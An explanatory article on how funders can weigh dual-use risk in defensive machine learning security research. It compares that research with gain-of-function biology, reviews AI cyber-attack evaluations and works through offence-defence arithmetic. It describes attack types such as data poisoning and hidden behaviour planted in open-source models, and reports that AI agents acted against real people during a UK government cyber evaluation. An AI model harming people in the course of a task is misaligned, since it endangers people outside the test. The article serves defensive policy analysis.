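# Managing dual-use risk when funding defensive machine learning security research

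## What defensive machine learning security research is and why funding it carries risk

Defensive machine learning security research protects machine learning systems from attack, or uses machine learning to protect other computer systems. A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of this research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for protection or harm with little or no change. A foundation or agency that pays for a better defence may therefore also be paying for a better attack, and it usually has to commit the money before anyone knows how the project will turn out. Biologists face a similar problem with gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties.

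### The two branches of the field

The first branch protects machine learning systems from attack. One example of such a system is an email filter trained on millions of messages to recognise fraud. An attacker can reword a fraudulent message until the filter lets it through, which researchers call a manipulated input. An attacker can also slip mislabelled messages into the training data to make the filter ignore one particular sender, which is called data poisoning. Someone who sends the filter enough test messages and records the answers can steal the model by training a copy, then practise on the copy in private. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, adds two further types of attack, which are recovering a model's inputs from its outputs and planting hidden behaviour in an open source model that other people download.

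The second branch uses machine learning to protect ordinary software. For example, a program might read a web server's code, find a place where the server accepts more data than the memory set aside for it can hold (a buffer overflow), and draft a correction. A flaw that an attacker could exploit is called a vulnerability.

Automated searches for software vulnerabilities predate the use of machine learning. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist who co-founded BIML, told Rik Farrow in a 2024 interview that his company had a grant in 1995 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to look for buffer overflows automatically. He said that work led to static analysis, the examination of code without running it, and later to a tool called Fortify. Automated searches now find more vulnerabilities. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable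 AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos identified more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in under a month, some of which human reviewers had missed for over twenty years.

### Why defence needs attacks

To show that a filter resists manipulation, researchers have to try to manipulate it. A weak attempt proves little, so a researcher with a new defence has to build the strongest attack available, often one designed for that defence. This is called red-teaming when the system's owner permits it. In a 2019 draft, the US standards agency NIST defined the field to include both the study of attackers' capabilities and the design of algorithms that can withstand them.

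The overlap is even closer in research that looks for software flaws. Maintainers can use a list of vulnerabilities to repair their software, but attackers can use the same list to find targets until every machine running the software has been repaired. Because search programs raise false alarms, researchers often confirm that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. The exploit helps persuade busy maintainers to fix the flaw, but an attacker who obtains it can use it without further development.

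AI and security companies accept that the same advances can help both attackers and defenders. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, reported on an open letter whose signatories include OpenAI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. They warned of more widespread AI-enabled attacks but also welcomed new ways to find and fix vulnerabilities that have piled up over years. Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, so their call for more spending on AI-powered defence should be treated with some caution, though the technical point that the same advances help both sides does not depend on their word.

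McGraw disputes how much attacking a system can achieve. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he told Farrow, referring to penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. Surviving every known attack shows only that those attacks fail. He prefers to examine a system's design and correct it. Design analysis needs far less offensive work, so it offers funders some defence at a lower risk. But it cannot replace attacks altogether, because somebody still has to test whether the corrected design withstands them.

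Research can also cause harm while it is running. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps on its own. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before most of the work resumed. If a specialised government institute can lose control of a test in this way, so can a university group on a small grant.

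### From taxonomy to exploit writing

Projects differ widely in how much they would hand to an attacker. The table arranges common types from the least to the most.

| Type of project | What it produces | What an attacker could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat taxonomy or design analysis | Categories of attack; lists of weak points | An idea of where to look, without a working method |
| Detection | A program that flags manipulated inputs, poisoned data or intrusions | A means of rehearsing attacks until one passes unnoticed |
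| Discovery and repair | A program that finds vulnerabilities and drafts corrections | The vulnerabilities, until users install the corrections |
| Benchmark of attack skill | A graded set of attack tasks | A way to measure and improve an attacking system |
| Automated exploit writing | A program that turns a vulnerability into a working exploit | The attack itself |

Work such as NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is at the low end. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In July 2026, the European Commission announced two plans that fall in the middle, one for research on making models robust against attack and one for a prize-style "Grand Challenge" on using AI to repair vulnerabilities.

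Further up the range, Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, recommended $400,000 to an organisation called Straumli for a benchmark of how well language model agents carry out cyber attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from a benchmark at the top of the range, ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and scores whether it can produce a complete exploit. A developer building a system that writes exploits needs a way to tell whether each change has improved it. A good benchmark provides one, so funding a benchmark can help that developer, even though it is not the same as funding the system itself.

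A project's type is only a first guide to its risk. A taxonomy that comes with working code for every entry carries much more risk than one without code, and a repair tool whose findings go only to the software's maintainers may carry less risk than its row in the table suggests.

### Who pays for the work and what a funder controls

Funding comes from foundations, government agencies, AI companies and funds that pool contributions from several of them. The Paris Peace Forum has compiled the main commitments. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had granted about $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023. The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2023, and in July 2026 it pledged another $100 million over five years. A core priority of the new pledge is protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats.

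Government agencies pay for most cybersecurity research in the G7 countries. In the United States, the National Science Foundation is the main funder of open university research that combines AI and security. In Canada, the research council and the signals-intelligence agency jointly fund publishable projects on robust and secure AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies initially put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The Common Good Cyber Fund, which combines money from a private foundation and five foreign ministries, expects to award at least $3.5 million in 2026.

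Very little of this reaches work on both AI and cyber attack. The Forum estimates that for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, philanthropies spend about $1 on AI safety and security, and that almost none of that dollar goes to such work. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the Forum wrote its paper to recruit funders. Still, one funder's preferences can strongly influence a field with so little funding. AI safety research grew after 2016 largely because of sustained support from one foundation, which applied the same priorities to fellowships, academic grants and new organisations.

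A funder can shape research before any application arrives by setting the scope of its call for proposals, for example by inviting work on repair tools and excluding work on exploit writing. It then selects among the applicants, decides whether to pay the grant at once or in parts, and can attach conditions on security and conduct. It may also help researchers get access to powerful models, which AI companies otherwise grant on their own terms, and it can agree with researchers in advance on what they will publish and what they will withhold. After publication the funder has little influence, because the grant agreement doesn't bind other people who download the tool.

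Timing also weakens that influence. A US philanthropy representative told the Forum that five months from call to payment is a likely best case. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. A risk judgement that was sound when the call opened may therefore be a model generation out of date when researchers start work.

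### A low-risk example: the Berryville grant

Open Philanthropy's grant to BIML is an example of the low end. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for research led by McGraw and named three pieces of work: a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning, a hypothesis about how a model's internal representation of data relates to its risks, and an architectural risk analysis, which means going through a system's design part by part and writing down what could go wrong in each. BIML announced the award on 27 January 2021. Its press release, available as Dark Reading's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) Gets $150,000 Open Philanthropy Grant* (2021), also listed talks, tutorials and publications among the grant's purposes.

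It is hard to tell what the money paid for. On its list of results, BIML dates the attack taxonomy to May 2019 and the first risk analysis, which covers 78 risks in a generic machine learning system, to January 2020. Both came out a year or more before the announcement. In later slides, McGraw presented the same three topics, almost word for word, as BIML's own research programme. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy was supporting a group already at work rather than commissioning something new.

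A series of videos followed in 2021 and 2022. In January 2024 BIML released an analysis of 81 risks in large language models, 23 of them in the part of the system that only the model's developer can inspect. McGraw presented it at the NDSS security symposium. BIML's list does not credit the grant for either, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed. McGraw told Farrow in 2024 that the group had ideas about the representation hypothesis but nothing it was willing to stand behind yet.

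The grant carried about as little risk as any in this field. Readers of BIML's lists learn that training data scraped from the internet can be poisoned, but the lists contain no code or procedure for poisoning it. The benefit is also limited, because a list of 81 risks can prevent attacks only if developers act on it, and there is no public measure of how many have.

### How capable AI systems now are at cyber attack

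In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment, although AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in a forthcoming model. In September, OpenAI confirmed that the model, GPT-6 Astra, met its Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, a model at that threshold can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise new ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step. The outside evaluator Irregular was more reserved in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its testers reported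 that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, but they saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

By December that reservation looked weaker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

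The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to alarms. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported, and the models could well do better with larger budgets or human guidance.

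Attacks outside the laboratory show signs of the same change. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, more AI-assisted attacks were reported to the Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This count is weaker evidence than the tests because it depends on what victims notice and choose to report.

These developments make funding tools riskier. According to the Forum, only a handful of states and highly specialised groups could make discoveries on the scale of Mythos's as recently as mid-2025. In 2020, a grant-funded search tool needed skilled people to interpret its output and turn it into an attack. A user can now connect such a tool to a model that does much of this work, for perhaps a few hundred dollars an attempt. AISI also thinks that better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions,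 could further improve the model's results. Many defensive projects build this kind of software.

A funded tool adds little risk if a model can already do the work unaided. The risk depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a result than without it. AISI did not measure how much the two models it tested would help a human attacker. Uplift also depends on who can use the strongest models. OpenAI's public versions have safeguards, but people can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, beyond the developer's control. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it would not predict whether they would match the jumps the leading models had made since February. The most worrying tool would be one that lets an open-weight model do what only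 a restricted model can do today.

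## How far the comparison with gain-of-function research holds

Much gain-of-function research in biology, such as altering a bacterium to make insulin, is uncontroversial. The dispute concerns experiments that make a virus or other pathogen more dangerous, usually to anticipate and prepare for natural outbreaks. The US government first paused funding for such experiments, then reviewed them project by project, and since July 2026 has banned federal funding for them. A funder of security research can draw on that record only where the two kinds of research carry similar dangers.

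### From the ferret experiments to the 2026 policy

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ferrets catch and transmit flu much as humans do, so the results suggested that a few mutations might produce a pandemic strain. Supporters said health officials could now watch for those mutations in wild viruses. Critics replied that an accident or a copycat could start the pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had supported both teams. The public argument began only when they tried to publish, after NIH had spent the money.

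The government issued a policy on dual-use biology in 2012 that covered 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing individual projects before funding them. That review covered only enhanced forms of viruses that might cause a pandemic. It also depended on the funding agency to refer its own proposals, and only a handful reached the reviewers.

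A broader policy followed in May 2024, and NIH said it merged and replaced the documents of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but on 5 May the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Members of Congress had already proposed changes. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, lists a Senate bill from February 2025 to stop grants to institutions doing such work, and two bills from March to create an independent board that would approve funding.

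Within two days of the order, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would take no more applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told grant holders to search their current projects for it. NIH began suspending and terminating work in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that nobody could be sure which rules applied until the replacement policy came out. That policy was due in early September 2025 and arrived more than ten months late.

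### The 2026 policy as a funder's instrument

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explained to members of a federation of biology societies that the new one starts from what an experiment might cause. It names seven outcomes:

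- greater harm from the agent;
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines;
- resistance to treatment, or an ability to evade detection;
- greater stability or easier spread;
- a change in the species or tissues that the agent infects;
- greater susceptibility in a human, animal or plant population;
- the re-creation of an extinct or eradicated agent.

The ban covers any project that could seriously damage society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of these outcomes. Such damage includes a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, or major trade losses in an agricultural product. NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

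Good safeguards do not make a banned project acceptable. Applicants with borderline work must write a risk mitigation plan that changes the experiment so that the banned outcome doesn't occur, and locks and training alone are not enough. According to a footnote, decision-makers should still weigh a contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible damage. The policy separately bars federal money for life sciences research involving foreign countries, institutions or people on an official list of concerns.

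Projects that could produce one of the seven outcomes are in a separate category and can receive money after a single government-wide review body concludes that they do not meet the definition of banned research. The body should normally finish its review within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The policy describes the body as independent, but the funding agencies set it up, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. Its independence will depend heavily on who those officials are.

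Researchers do most of the sorting. Before applying, a lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps write a risk-benefit analysis. The institution also appoints an official to certify applications, and it trains its researchers every year. These duties continue after the award, and a researcher whose project may have crossed into the banned category must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

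An agency can withdraw money from anyone who breaks these rules and bar them from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Every award must make compliance a condition of payment, so a violation could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The government uses that law to recover money it paid because of false statements.

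Researchers have an incentive to classify their own work as safe, so the review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The penalties could cause the opposite problem, because a scientist who risks a five-year exclusion for missing a danger will probably report anything doubtful, and harmless projects could then swamp the reviewers. A small foundation can copy the written statement and the random audit at little cost, but not the penalties, since it controls only its own grants.

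The ban does not stop foundations and other private donors from funding this kind of work. Institutions covered by the U.S. Government policy must report privately funded work of this kind to their main federal funder each year. The policy notes that stopping such work altogether would take new legislation.

#### Computational work

The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign entity. A federally funded team may therefore build a model that designs new forms of a virus, and the policy applies only when someone proposes to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office will instead convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. Some scientists want more than monitoring. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that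 dual-use policies should reflect the risks from AI, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire.

The exemption makes some sense in biology, because turning a design into a living virus takes a laboratory, materials and skill. Software has no equivalent step, and an exploit that works on a researcher's laptop will usually work on someone else's. A security funder that copied the exemption would therefore exempt almost everything it ought to review.

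#### Missing guidance and vague wording

Agencies still have to explain how they will apply the policy, which sets two different deadlines for this. One section allows 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026 if counted from the policy's date, or on 25 November if counted from its release. Another allows 180 days, which would end in mid-January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School was still advising researchers, in its list of regulatory changes, to watch for guidance, and none appears to have come out by early December. There is also no public sign of the review body, which was due in October.

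NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the review body both exist, and some teams have been waiting since mid-2025. A funder that intends to suspend a category of work should have its reviewers in place first.

Critics also object to the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quoted Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls. He thought the policy could be applied in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Another critic believed the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The government had claimed the opposite when it released the policy. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness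 office, described "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and stated that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research.

So far, the critics have the stronger argument. Whether a project is banned or merely needs review can depend on the phrase "substantial risk", which the policy never defines. It defines "potential" as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but sets no upper limit on that likelihood. Changing the species a virus infects is one of the seven outcomes, and virologists do this routinely when they adapt a human virus to grow in mice. Whether such a project needs review depends on how an official interprets "significant negative societal consequences". Worked examples in the guidance could settle many of these cases. Returning to a list would be even clearer, but the list would miss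 any danger its compilers had not thought of.

### Carrying the idea over to AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses an AI version of gain-of-function research, in which researchers deliberately build dangerous abilities into a system to study them. The comparison is attractive because a security researcher builds a stronger attack to prepare a defence, much as a virologist enhances a virus to prepare for a worse one. In both fields the researcher gains a publication, and most of the risk falls on other people.

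It is less clear whether the category makes sense for AI. In one online debate, a participant suggested separating ordinary capabilities, which people want a system to have, from gain of function, meaning abilities that no sane person wants it to have. One example was a model's ability to tell testing from real use. The participant conceded that there is no sharp line between the two. People who worry a great deal about AI would call a system's ability to improve itself dangerous, while others would call it progress.

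This definition works badly for security because plenty of sane people, including software maintainers, want a model that finds vulnerabilities. A reply in the same debate suggested a better approach, in which AI researchers name the particular abilities they consider dangerous. Biologists who worry about gain of function similarly have a few properties in mind, such as how severe a disease is, how easily it spreads and which species it infects, and they don't worry about bacteria that make insulin. The reply gave the example of training a general-purpose model to find zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. The 2026 policy takes a similar approach, as it also starts from named outcomes.

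The debate also produced an objection to any outright ban. If nobody may build a dangerous system, nobody can test a proposed safeguard against one until a real threat emerges. Participants considered restricting such experiments to very simple systems. That lowers the risk, but a defence that works on a toy model may fail on a large one, so the experiment would provide less of the knowledge that justified it.

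### Where the dangers differ

A virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread without anyone's help. Such leaks have not been uncommon, according to a *BMJ* article by Chris Baraniuk that Homeland Security News Wire summarised. Most leaked attack code does nothing until somebody runs it. But the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, spread faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. AI agents can also cause unintended harm during a test, as AISI's did. For self-spreading programs and agents, a funder should take accidental escape nearly as seriously as a biologist would.

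Software looks worse than biology in one respect, which is how easily it can be copied. A laboratory has to grow, store and ship a live virus to pass it on, but anyone can duplicate a file in seconds, and its author can't recall the copies. Published methods and genetic sequences in biology also spread freely, and the policy counts such an "information hazard" among the harms it covers. But a person who downloads an attack tool already has most of what they need for an attack, while the reader of a virology paper still needs a laboratory.

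That also affects who can repeat the work. Skill and good advice still matter a great deal in biology. SecureBio and RAND examined a 2025 study in which novices used language models for laboratory work, and found that the models often gave them wrong instructions. In cyber attacks, AISI's tests showed that a model can cheaply supply much of the skill. Easy reproduction makes releasing a tool more harmful, but it also makes refusing a grant less useful, since a refusal delays the tool by only a month if ten other groups could build it next month.

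Software flaws can usually be fixed faster than vaccines can be developed and delivered. Even the first authorised Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally quickly, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, and countries then had to manufacture and deliver billions of doses. A maintainer can sometimes correct a software flaw in a day and send the correction out over the internet. But hospitals and factories often run old software for years. Machine learning systems can also be harder to repair than ordinary programs. An email filter retrained to catch one manipulated message will often miss a slightly different one.

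The most important difference is whether the danger existed before the research. A vulnerability is already in the software when a researcher finds it, and an attacker may also know about it. Reporting it lets the maintainer remove it, which can make everyone safer. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's viruses were not known to exist in nature, and creating them did not eliminate an existing danger. The researchers' defenders could argue only that nature might eventually have produced something similar.

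A gain-of-function-style ban would be a mistake for most vulnerability research, but it is much better suited to projects that create a new attacking system. A model trained to write exploits did not exist before the grant, its users can copy it without limit, and fixing one flaw does not make it harmless, because it can be used against others.

### Measuring an ability and increasing it

Funders should distinguish between testing a model for dangerous abilities and training it to have more of them, though people often call both "dangerous capability research". Running an existing model against ExploitBench and recording its score leaves the model unchanged, while training it on thousands of successful exploits makes it more dangerous. The biological equivalents are sequencing a virus from a sick bird and breeding that virus to spread through the air.

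Some projects partly reveal what a model can do and partly give attackers something new. To measure a model's abilities fully, a tester will build better scaffolding and let the model try many times. This doesn't change the model, but an attacker could reuse the scaffolding. Switching off a model's safeguards for a test, as AISI did, reveals an ability the model already has, but publishing a way to switch them off gives that ability to people who lacked it.

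Occasionally researchers have to make a model more capable to measure its risk. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attack. They did this to find out what a malicious user could achieve by downloading and retraining the model, since testing the original would not have shown this. The retrained versions still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered to customers. OpenAI could keep these versions inside the company, but a university group with shared servers and departing students would find that harder, so the same experiment would be riskier there.

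The practical question for a grant application is what the project will create. A table of scores does little to help an attacker, but a retrained model, a collection of working exploits or an improved attack program may help a lot, even if the applicant describes the whole project as an evaluation.

### A test by outcome

The following four proposed questions adapt the 2026 policy to security research. No funder has yet published results from using them.

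1. Will the project create an ability to attack that likely attackers cannot already get, or carry a substantial risk of creating one?
2. Could someone use that ability to do serious harm outside the project?
3. Would the danger remain after defenders had had a reasonable time to make repairs?
4. Could the researchers reach the same defensive result without creating the ability?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the proposal can go through ordinary scientific review with a routine check for misuse. If both answers are yes, someone independent of the applicant and the programme officer backing the project should review it before the funder commits money. If the third answer is also yes, the funder should not support the project in its current form. The fourth answer then helps the funder decide whether to ask for a redesign or decline, with a rare exception possible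 when the defensive need is urgent and the researchers can keep the result contained.

The two projects in the table are invented. In the first, a university team tests five open-weight models on software flaws that maintainers fixed two years ago, works on an isolated network and publishes only the scores. In the second, a company trains an open-weight model to write exploits for current software, to generate practice attacks for its intrusion detector. The company plans to release the model for other defenders to use.

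| Question | Testing existing models on old flaws | Training and releasing an exploit-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| New ability to attack? | No. The models and the flaws are already public. | Yes. Anyone could download an ability that developers of the strongest models now restrict. |
| Serious harm outside the project? | Unlikely. Some machines still have the old flaws, but the scores do not help an attacker reach them. | Yes. Many organisations run the same software. |
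| Danger remains after repairs? | No. Corrections have been available for two years. | Yes. The model can look for other flaws, and nobody can recall it. |
| Same result without the new ability? | Does not arise. | Probably. The detector could practise on exploits that are already public. |

The university project goes to ordinary review. The company's project goes back for a redesign. If the company agrees to use published exploits and release only the detector, the answer to the first question is probably no. Small changes can also make a project riskier. If the university team decided to build and publish software that helps the models score higher, an attacker could use it, and the funder would have to ask the questions again.

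The first question contains the same undefined phrase, "substantial risk", that critics attack in the US policy. A funder can narrow the phrase by choosing a reference point in advance, such as the score of the best open-weight model on a named benchmark on the day of the decision. It would then answer yes for any project likely to produce a freely available tool that clearly beats that score. Benchmarks miss some abilities, so a reviewer would still need discretion to answer yes for a tool that scores poorly. The reference point will also rise as better models come out. A training project that deserves refusal in January may add little to what is freely available by December, so a funder that refused it should be willing to reconsider.

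## Estimating whether a project helps defenders more than attackers

A proposal that passes the four questions may still help both attackers and defenders, so the funder has to judge which side would gain more once both have the result. Researchers call this comparison the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that the phrase comes from military studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win.

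Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied the idea to individual pieces of research. They wrote after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, so their framework concerns whether to publish work that already exists. A funder can use the same reasoning when deciding whether to support a project, by assuming that it succeeds and its results become public.

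### What each side would gain

Attackers gain little from a result they would have had anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing about it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A result helps attackers who lack it only if they can use it. That depends on whether they read research, how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack, and whether they can learn from a defence how to defeat it, for example by studying a detector to avoid it.

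The attackers who gain most are therefore those who are skilled enough to use the result but could not have found it themselves, a group the framework places in a "Goldilocks zone". A leading intelligence agency gains little from a search method its own staff could have devised, and a petty criminal gains little from a theoretical paper. Working exploit code brings beginners into the zone, and a trained model helps groups that could not afford to train one. AI models have probably widened the zone since 2020.

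The same two conditions apply to defenders, since a warning is of little use to people who already knew about the danger. But defenders also need a fix, so their gain depends on how many people will work on one, whether an effective one is possible, and how much time and money it takes to deploy. A company can correct its own website in one place, whereas a fix for physical equipment may require a visit to every building. For example, in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

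Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument applicants often make, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each of ten groups could excuse itself by pointing to the other nine. Even a small funder's refusal would delay attackers more in this field than in one with many funders.

They also advise judging a line of research instead of a single paper. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon began to remove that weakness. A funder should be similarly wary of an applicant who says a tool is harmless because it usually fails to exploit the flaws it finds.

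### Why AI may differ from ordinary software

Software security has a long tradition of openness, and researchers who released text generators after GPT-2 borrowed its arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those arguments worked for software because a maintainer can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws are also common enough that an attacker may well find the same flaw a researcher does.

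Misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it exploits people's everyday habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and no patch can stop employees from recognising their boss by voice. Detection may help, but attackers can train against a detector. Filtering the output of Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, through a detector left articles that were harder to catch. A voice detector would also have to listen to ordinary calls and would sometimes raise false alarms.

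Defenders may also have less to learn than attackers from published AI research, because large technology companies employ many AI researchers and could discover much of it themselves, while most criminals could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

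One branch of defensive machine learning security, finding flaws in ordinary software, produces the kind of knowledge they considered favourable to defence. The other, research on fooling or poisoning machine learning systems, is closer to the AI cases that worried them, because a fix may be partial or may not exist.

Later work has weakened the case that growing investment in software security may eventually favour defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides invest more, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later, once defenders have found most of the holes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that this is reassuring only if companies make the investment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that few are likely to do so in time, because many organisations struggle with basic security and an attacker needs only one weakness. The *International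 AI Safety Report 2026* lists how to steer the balance between attackers and defenders as an open question.

None of these works measures the balance. They identify what it depends on, and a small calculation can show how much each part matters.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A widely used piece of software has 100 unfixed flaws. With existing tools, attackers exploit 10 of them in a year. A funder is considering a project to build a much better search tool. Once attackers have the tool too, they could exploit in a year 40% of whatever flaws remain unfixed.

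Suppose defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws before attackers get the tool. Then 100(1 − *f*) flaws remain, and attackers use 40% of them:

harm with the project = 0.4 × 100(1 − *f*) = 40(1 − *f*)

The project reduces harm only if attackers use fewer than 10 flaws, so *f* must exceed 75%. Even if defenders fix 60 flaws, attackers use 16 of the remaining 40 and the public is worse off than before.

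The threshold is high because the tool makes attackers four times as successful, so defenders have to fix three-quarters of the flaws to break even. They would have to fix half if the tool doubled attackers' success, and 90% if it increased their success tenfold.

The threshold also depends on how many flaws defenders would have fixed without the tool. If they would have fixed 20, attackers would have used 10% of the other 80, or 8 flaws. The project then has to keep the number of flaws attackers use below 8, which raises the threshold to 80%.

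#### Delay, leaks and rediscovery

Suppose that maintainers can fix 10 flaws a month with the tool, and that the funder expects attackers to get it after nine months. The table compares this plan with three ways it could go differently. The counts of flaws used are for one year.

| What happens | Flaws fixed before attackers have the tool | Flaws used without the project | Flaws used with the project |
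|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | 90 | 10 | 4 |
| Repairs start three months late | 60 | 10 | 16 |
| The tool leaks after two months | 20 | 10 | 32 |
| Attackers would build their own tool by month six anyway | 60 | 40 | 16 |

Attackers use 16 flaws in both the late-repair case and the independent-rediscovery case, but the project increases harm in the first and reduces it in the second. With late repairs, attackers use 6 more flaws than they would have without the project. With rediscovery, they use 24 fewer, because without the project they would have had a powerful tool and 100 open flaws.

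A funder won't know in advance whether a tool will leak. If the chance of the two-month leak is *p*, and everything otherwise goes to plan, the expected harm is 32*p* + 4(1 − *p*). This exceeds 10 once *p* is above about 21%, so a project that looks safe when everything goes to plan is not worth funding if the chance of an early leak is one in four.

The funder can treat rediscovery in the same way. If there is an even chance that attackers would build the tool themselves in the same period, the expected harm without the project is 25, halfway between 10 and 40. Defenders then need to fix only 37.5% of the flaws for the project to help. Applicants have an incentive to claim that attackers are about to catch up, so the funder should ask for evidence, such as what freely available tools can already do.

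A flaw should count as fixed only when users have installed the patch, because publishing a patch also tells attackers where to look. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The attacker first ran code on a victim's machine in under four hours, and few organisations install patches that quickly.

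### Repair is often the bottleneck

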